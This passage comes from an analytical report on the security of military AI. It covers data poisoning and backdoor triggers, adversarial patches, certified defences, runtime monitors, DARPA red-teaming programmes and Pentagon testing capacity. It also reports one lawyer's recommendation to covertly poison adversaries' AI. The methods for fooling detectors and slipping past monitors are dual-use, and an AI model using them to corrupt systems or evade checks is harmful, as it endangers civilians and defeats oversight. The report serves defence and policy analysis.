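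Investigators would first have to establish that an attack had happened. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 of every 100 mistaken strikes result from sabotage, and that a forensic test detects 80 per cent of sabotage but also flags 10 per cent of ordinary faults. The test would flag 4 real cases and 9 or 10 false ones, so about 70 per cent of its findings of sabotage would be wrong. Natural trojans, the shortcuts that models learn from clean data, make this kind of error plausible. Even a correct finding of sabotage would not identify who was responsible.

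Uncertainty can delay retaliation, which is often good, but it can also lead a government to blame whichever rival it already distrusts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023) warns that poisoned data in nuclear command systems could cause paralysis or unintended escalation.

### Is it legal to poison a rival's data in peacetime?

The law of armed conflict can regulate data poisoning during a war. If an army can reasonably expect the poisoning to injure people, it may count as an attack, and the usual duties to spare civilians then apply. But Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, points out in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that states do most data poisoning before a war starts, when this law does not yet apply. Even if the poisoned data causes harm later, the law does not cover the earlier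 poisoning.

White suggests filling this gap with the Martens Clause, an old principle that appeals to basic humanity in cases treaties do not cover. He admits that most lawyers think the clause also applies only in war, and that it would not provide precise rules. He would use it to ask whether the harm was foreseeable, whether civilians depend on the system and whether anyone could undo the damage.

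Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, are more permissive. In Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, they ask whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to develop AI. They think this is unlikely to count as a use of force, so the main obstacle is the rule against intervention, which forbids one state to coerce another in matters that the other has a right to decide for itself. Sabotage meant to dictate China's actions might break this rule, but a carefully designed operation that only slowed its research might not. They stress that they are not recommending such operations.

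Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing for the Lieber Institute, recommends poisoning adversaries' military AI. He argues that US intelligence agencies and the military could do this as a covert action, which requires the president's approval and notice to Congress. He would have them voluntarily apply wartime principles by targeting only military systems and designing triggers that work only in specific military situations. He accepts that adversaries may blame the United States if a corrupted system kills civilians.

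White and Conti disagree partly about whether an attacker can control the effects. White says poisoned data rarely stay within one military system, because armed forces and civilians share and reuse datasets. Conti's safeguards depend on keeping the effects narrow. He also counts "increasing the risk of operational miscalculation" among the benefits, and mentions misfires as one possible result. A misfire may help the United States during a war, but it could start one if it caused an accidental strike during a crisis.

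Corn and Jensen's view could also help prevent escalation. If planting poisoned data is not a use of force, the victim has no right to respond with force in self-defence. A government that discovers a backdoor would then have a legal reason to protest instead of attacking, although frightened leaders might attack anyway.

### Leaving nuclear warning systems alone

Rivals could promise not to poison, deceive or break into each other's nuclear warning systems. Each country would have a selfish reason to keep this promise, because corrupting its rival's warning system may cause the rival to launch at it by mistake. A country might therefore sensibly leave these systems alone even if it expects its rival to cheat.

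The main objection is that nobody could verify the promise. Nuclear treaties often relied on physical measurements. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range weapons banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no comparable test. Even a model's owner can't reliably search it for backdoors, and armed forces keep their use of AI secret. The timing is also poor, because New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

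Hayes notes that US early-warning systems support regional forces and allies as well as defending the United States against nuclear attack. In a conventional missile war, an enemy would therefore have a strong reason to blind them, even if it had promised in peacetime not to. A promise could still make planners hesitate, but if the victim discovered a breach during a crisis, it might be more alarmed than if there had been no promise.

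Some measures avoid this problem because they do not depend on trusting a rival. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls on every nuclear-armed country to review its own systems for the risks that AI adds. Fujimoto and Benz also favour confidence-building measures, in which rivals reduce risk by sharing information instead of accepting limits. For example, rivals could agree in advance whom to call after a mistaken strike and what evidence to hand over, so they would not have to negotiate this while deciding whether to retaliate.

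## Can testing and defence keep up with the attacks?

Testing and defence can keep up with attacks that engineers expect, but probably not with an enemy who changes methods in secret. Each known defence works against particular kinds of attack, and most reduce accuracy or require extra money or time. Engineers may need only days or weeks to repair a flaw, but the army has to notice it first, which could take months. Meanwhile, US forces are fielding AI faster, and the Pentagon's independent testing office has lost most of its civilian staff.

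### Training a model on attacks

In adversarial training, engineers attack a model while they train it. Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training instead looks for parameters that

minimise the average of the largest *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), with the size of *δ* no greater than *ε*.

For each picture, a program searches for the change that raises the loss most, then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on the altered picture. If the search takes ten steps, training needs roughly eleven times as much computing as ordinary training.

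The method works best when engineers know what the attack looks like. RAND's detector recovered almost completely from radar reflectors after the team retrained it on images containing them. But the protection covers only the kind and size of change used in the search, so a model hardened against faint changes to every pixel may still miss a vehicle with a bold printed patch.

Adversarial training also tends to make a model less accurate on ordinary pictures. Part of a model's accuracy comes from thousands of faint clues, which an attacker can alter all at once to mislead it. Adversarial training teaches the model to ignore those clues, even in pictures that nobody has altered.

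Armed forces do not publish how much accuracy their detectors lose on normal vehicles when hardened against adversarial patterns, but invented figures can show when the loss is worth accepting. Suppose an ordinary detector finds 95 per cent of normal vehicles and 10 per cent of vehicles with an adversarial pattern, while a hardened one finds 88 and 60 per cent. The hardened detector finds more vehicles overall once more than about 12 per cent of them carry the pattern. The enemy decides how many of its vehicles carry the pattern, and would have more reason to use it if the army chose the ordinary detector.

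### What a certificate guarantees

Even after adversarial training, a better search might still find a change that the training missed. Certified robustness rules this out for changes below a stated size, with a mathematical proof that none of them can alter the model's answer on a given picture.

One common method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of a picture, has the model classify each copy and takes the most common answer. If *σ* is the strength of the noise and *p* is the chance that the model gives that answer on a noisy copy, the answer cannot change as long as the length of *δ* is less than

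*σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The length of *δ* is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. When *σ* is 0.25 and *p* is 0.99, the limit is about 0.58.

In the earlier example of a picture made of 3,072 numbers, changing each number by 0.01 gives a change of length about 0.55, which the guarantee barely covers. But turning a single black pixel white changes three numbers by 1 each, giving a length of 1.73, which is already too large. A printed patch changes hundreds of pixels, so the guarantee doesn't cover it either.

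The method also takes a lot of computing. Showing with 99.9 per cent confidence that *p* is at least 0.99 takes 688 noisy copies that all get the same answer. Video at 30 frames a second would need over 20,000 runs of the model every second. Stronger noise raises the limit but hides more of the picture, which lowers accuracy.

Other certificates do cover patches. Suppose a model divides a picture 32 pixels wide into 32 overlapping vertical strips, each four pixels wide. It classifies each strip separately and chooses the answer with the most votes. A patch five pixels wide can touch at most eight strips. At worst, it switches eight votes from the leading answer to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by 16, so it cannot change the result if the lead is more than 16 votes. But each strip shows very little of an object such as a lorry, so the model makes more mistakes on pictures without a patch.

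With either method, the certificate guarantees that the answer will stay the same, not that it is right. A detector that mistakes a milk lorry for a launcher can have a valid certificate for that wrong answer. Certificates also don't help against a good decoy or a false document.

### Protecting the data and limiting the model

Records of data origin mainly defend against poisoning. Developers record where each item came from, who labelled it and what anyone changed. They can also store a digital fingerprint, a short number computed from the file that almost certainly changes if the file does. If an attacker bought an expired web address and put different pictures there, the fingerprints would no longer match. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets rules for operational testing of AI systems, requires a definition of the training data's history and "pedigree".

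Such a record shows where data came from, but not whether it is true. Drone footage of lorries that the enemy painted to deceive would still have a perfect record. The records may be most useful after someone discovers a poisoned source, because engineers can then find every model that learned from it. The drawback is that an army must recheck or give up data with no known history, which includes much of the public web.

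Isolation limits what the model can do, on the assumption that an enemy will eventually fool it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends separating critical software from the rest and using runtime assurance, in which a simpler, more trusted program typically monitors the complex one and takes over if it leaves safe limits. For example, the simpler program could turn a drone back at a boundary even if the navigation model directed it onward. The simpler program can easily check position and speed, but it cannot determine whether the vehicle below is a launcher.

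The National Academies recommend monitoring deployed models to defend against backdoors, because testers cannot try every possible trigger. Testers can instead simulate a backdoor attack and check whether the monitor detects the failure. Monitoring works best when the attack causes a general drop in performance, since a single wrong label might look normal.

An enemy can also exploit the safe fallback. If a drone flies home whenever its sensors disagree, the enemy can end its mission by making them disagree. A lost mission is usually better than a strike on the wrong vehicle, but an air-defence battery that shuts down during a missile attack may be worse than one that makes mistakes.

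Using varied models and sensors limits how many systems one attack can fool, provided their flaws differ. The wish for speed may discourage this variety. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who runs the Pentagon's network agency, said in November 2026 that US forces could not move fast enough without a standard architecture (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*). A standard architecture could still support variety if it let units swap models easily, but flaws in the architecture itself would affect every unit that used it.

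### Why a fixed test shows little

*White paper* (2026), on moving civilian research into defence, argues that testing a model only under normal conditions provides no evidence of how it behaves when an adversary is present. Adding some known attacks to the test helps less than one might expect.

Suppose one printed pattern in a million fools a detector. A test with 10,000 random patterns has a 1 per cent chance of including one that works. An attacker who has a copy of the detector and tries five million patterns has a more than 99 per cent chance of finding one. An attacker who can calculate which changes increase the detector's error will need far fewer tries.

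A defence can also pass a test because the test uses outdated attacks. For example, the alarm software in the umbrella experiments would have looked useful in a fixed test with the basic pattern, but it missed nearly every attack designed to evade it.

The Pentagon's manual partly addresses this problem. It requires testers to keep an independent data set that developers never see and that includes examples unlike the training data. This stops developers from tuning a model to the test, but the test data does not change in response to a defence, as an enemy's attacks would.

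A red team is a group of people with permission to act as the enemy. They can study the system, see what fails and try something else. They can also combine methods, such as jamming one sensor while a printed pattern misleads another. If they succeed, engineers have a specific flaw to repair, but if they fail, the result applies only to a team with that skill, time and access to the system.

Most red teams for AI are not set up for battlefield attacks. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that these teams focus on flaws in single models and overlook how models, users and surroundings interact. *RedPhys* (2026) finds that existing benchmarks mostly test whether a model produces or refuses harmful text, and do not systematically cover attacks on its visual input.

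Finding people qualified to run these tests is also difficult. *AI Integrity* (2026) calls for red-team exercises led by the US government, but says that traditional cybersecurity teams typically lack expertise in attacking models, while machine-learning specialists may lack a hostile state's operational skills. The paper is also unsure how to red-team the poisoning of pretraining data. This is a serious gap, because ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoors that researchers planted this way.

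### What DARPA has tried

DARPA launched its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme to develop defences against broad categories of attack, because existing defences targeted specific, predefined attacks (DARPA, 2019).

DARPA's *GARD* lists four public products. Armory is a virtual testbed where researchers can run repeatable attacks on a defence. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which predates GARD, provides software for attacking and defending models. APRICOT is a dataset for studying physical patch attacks on object detectors, and a collection from Google contains simple defences for researchers to practise on.

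Matt Turek, a deputy director of one of DARPA's offices, said GARD had also built "state-of-the-art defenses" against patches and noise, and that the Pentagon's AI office had received some of GARD's tools. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). GARD left researchers with much better ways to test defences, but none of its four public products guarantees protection against deception in general.

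In March 2025 DARPA began soliciting proposals for SABER, a two-year programme to build a red team for battlefield AI. Researchers had mostly tested attacks in simulations or under close control. DARPA's *SABER* states that the attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks "remain largely unknown". That uncertainty is a reason not to treat the lack of demonstrations, which sceptics can point to, as evidence of safety.

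The Pentagon was also poorly prepared to test its AI against attacks. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025), the Army officer who manages the programme, told potential bidders that no part of the department had proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams, and that it had no test grounds for combined physical, digital and cyber attacks. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he said earlier work had focused too much on the model. SABER's team may also attack the surroundings, sensors, stored data and the links between them.

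The plan has two nine-month exercises. In one, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. In the other, it tries to make an autonomous drone fail at reconnaissance or a strike. DARPA scores the red team with

*R* = 1/(*θ*ₚ*P* + *θ*ₜ*T* + *θ*꜀*C*).

Here *P* is the share of its performance that the vehicle or drone keeps under attack, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, and the three weights *θ* add up to one. The aim is to raise *R* by 40 per cent over the first experiment.

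An attack can score higher without doing more damage. Suppose the three measures are weighted equally, the vehicle keeps 80 per cent of its speed, and *T* and *C* are both 0.6. The red team could reach the 40 per cent goal by cutting time and cost to about 0.31 each, without slowing the vehicle any further. Cheaper attacks matter to the dispute with the sceptics, who doubt that an enemy would find them worthwhile, but readers of the results would need separate figures for speed, time and cost.

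DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes a programme with a limited scope. The red team will work with several levels of knowledge about its target and test whether poisoned data gets into retraining. However, SABER excludes language models, and bidders were told to assume that the vehicles work independently, so the programme will reveal little about staff software or errors that spread between systems. Improving the defences is also outside its scope, although the red team will share what it learns.

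No SABER results were public by early December 2026. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract in February, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. If the programme's 24 months began with the February contract, the first exercise will finish in early 2027 and the drone exercise late that year. Outsiders may learn little even then, because participants need a secret-level security clearance and DARPA must approve anything they publish.

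### Fewer testers and faster fielding

The Pentagon's rules and guidance for testing AI leave gaps. Under the 2024 manual, testers are to consider adversarial attacks and examine a model together with the rest of its system. As issued, the manual does not apply to generative AI, which includes language models, because test procedures were not mature enough. The 2025 guidebook recommends adversarial and continuous testing, but it is not binding and does not cover decision aids that do not act physically. A separate guidebook for AI-enabled systems appeared in February 2025, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*.

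The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the office that approves exceptions to the manual, independently checks whether new weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink. Its civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, and 90 of the 173 weapons came off its oversight list, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). On those figures, the office went from about 1.6 weapons per civilian employee to about 2.8. This doesn't count military staff or any weapons added since.

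GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the changes streamlined some processes but left remaining staff with more work than they could handle. Some had to assess weapons outside their expertise, and electronic warfare was one of the areas where expertise was missing. Hegseth had said the cuts removed redundant work and would save $300 million a year. The armed services still run their own tests, so a weapon that leaves the list is still tested, but it loses an independent check.

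The Pentagon's fastest-moving programmes get the least oversight. As of February 2026, the oversight list kept by DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, included 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on a fast track for buying new equipment, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). In *Test and Evaluation Resources*, DOT&E asks for more cyber red teams, test ranges for unmanned systems and staff who can measure the risks of AI.

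The demand for testing will probably grow. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new command for drones and other unmanned systems is due to start operating by 1 October 2027. That may be before SABER finishes its drone exercise. Allied forces' ability to test their systems is harder to judge. The Dutch work on detecting poisoned pictures is useful research, but it does not demonstrate the capacity to test a whole force's AI in the field.

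### The race to repair

Optimists can point to the history of electronic warfare. When one side jams a radio frequency, the other moves to a new one, and the first side builds a jammer that follows. Neither side has a permanent defence, and the advantage goes to whichever finds and fixes problems faster. Software suits this contest because engineers can send a new version to thousands of machines, whereas changing a radio may require new parts. Hegseth's policy of rapid updates relies on similar reasoning.

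Adversarial attacks are harder to detect than jamming. Operators usually notice jamming because a screen fills with noise or a link drops. If a printed pattern hides a launcher, nothing on the screen looks wrong. Zhang and colleagues at RAND allowed days to weeks for developing a countermeasure, but that period begins only once someone has noticed the attack.

A retrained model also needs new tests, because retraining can shift parameters throughout the model. A repair that helps the detector recognise painted launchers might make it flag buses. The manual calls for engineers to repeat training and checks until the model meets its requirements.

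Suppose the enemy needs 30 days to build a new attack and starts only when the last one stops working. The army is then exposed for *D*/(*D* + 30) of the time, where *D* is the number of days needed to detect the attack, repair the model and recertify it. The figures in the table are invented, but a seven-day repair is within RAND's estimate.

| Detection | Repair | Recertification | Share of time exposed |
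|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 7 days | 30 days | 76% |
| 60 days | 6 hours | 30 days | 75% |
| 60 days | 7 days | None | 69% |
| 3 days | 7 days | 30 days | 57% |
| 3 days | 7 days | 3 days | 30% |
| 3 days | 6 hours | 3 days | 17% |

Cutting the repair from a week to six hours barely helps while detection takes 60 days, but it helps much more once detection and recertification take only three days each. Skipping recertification saves time but could deploy a worse model. The calculation is also optimistic, because an enemy who keeps the next attack ready can leave the army exposed almost all the time.

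An army can discover an attack sooner by assigning more staff to recheck the detector's results. Suppose the enemy paints vehicles with a pattern that hides them from the detector, and people recheck 1 per cent of the vehicles it did not flag. If 20 vehicles a day carry the pattern, they will find the first after about five days on average. If only one a day carries it, they will need about 100 days. An enemy who uses a pattern sparingly can therefore keep it working much longer, though it hides fewer vehicles each day.

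A bill in the US Senate would speed up reporting but not detection. Large AI contractors would have to tell the Pentagon about security incidents within 72 hours and serious vulnerabilities within seven days, according to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026). Both periods start only when the company discovers the problem.

The US Army wants AI agents to detect and block intruders on its networks automatically. This could speed up the response to attacks that arrive through a network, but Harper (2026), in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*, reported that an Army official worried enemies would attack the agents too. This is an example of Perrow's warning that safeguards add new ways to fail.

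### Stopping the spread

An army that cannot prevent every first failure can still limit what follows.

| Measure | How it limits the damage | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on automatic action | A system stops after a set number of actions until a person renews its authority | The system may stop during a real mass attack |
| Independent confirmation | A second source, with no shared sensor, model or report, has to support the claim | The army may reject real targets that only one source can see |
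| Pauses | People get time to notice an error before the next step | A mobile target may leave, and the enemy may learn to cause pauses |
| Rollback | Engineers restore an earlier version and withdraw the faulty one's output | The army loses recent improvements |

In the earlier targeting chain, each of four handovers passed on an error 90 per cent of the time, so out of 100 false detections, about 66 reached the rocket battery. A detector that made half as many false detections would cut that number to about 33. Keeping the old detector but adding independent confirmation at one handover, so that only 20 per cent of errors got through there, would cut it to about 15. Doing both would cut it to about seven.

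But confirmation does not help when the detector misses a launcher, because there is no report to check. Preventing those misses requires a better detector or another kind of sensor. Measures against spread therefore work much better against false alarms and false documents than against camouflage.

Limits on automatic action work even when nobody understands the fault. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute for 45 minutes, so a limit that halted its trading after five minutes might have kept the loss near $50 million. An army could similarly cap how many targets a battery may engage before an officer reviews its actions.

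Rollback needs more preparation. Engineers must keep a version they have good reason to trust, and know which reports the faulty version produced. If the poison entered the training data years earlier, every saved version may contain the same backdoor. Restoring old software without understanding the fault can also make the failure worse, as it did at Knight. Releasing an update to a few units first would limit the damage from an obvious failure like CrowdStrike's, but a dormant backdoor would pass through that stage unnoticed.

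Lohn expects some attacks on the model to succeed, which favours isolation, fallbacks and redundant sensors. Zhang and colleagues prioritise sensor fusion and other ways to make attacks require more resources. The National Academies put ordinary cyber defence first because it probably protects against most adversarial attacks. Hershkovitz is concerned about poisoned sources, which makes it more important to have records of where data came from and procedures for working without a suspect model.

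If Eckersley and Scharre are right about connected systems, pauses and limits on automatic action matter more than small gains in accuracy. Hegseth's policy depends most on detecting bad models and restoring earlier ones. Replacing a model every month is much easier to justify if soldiers can report a bad version and have the old one back the next day.
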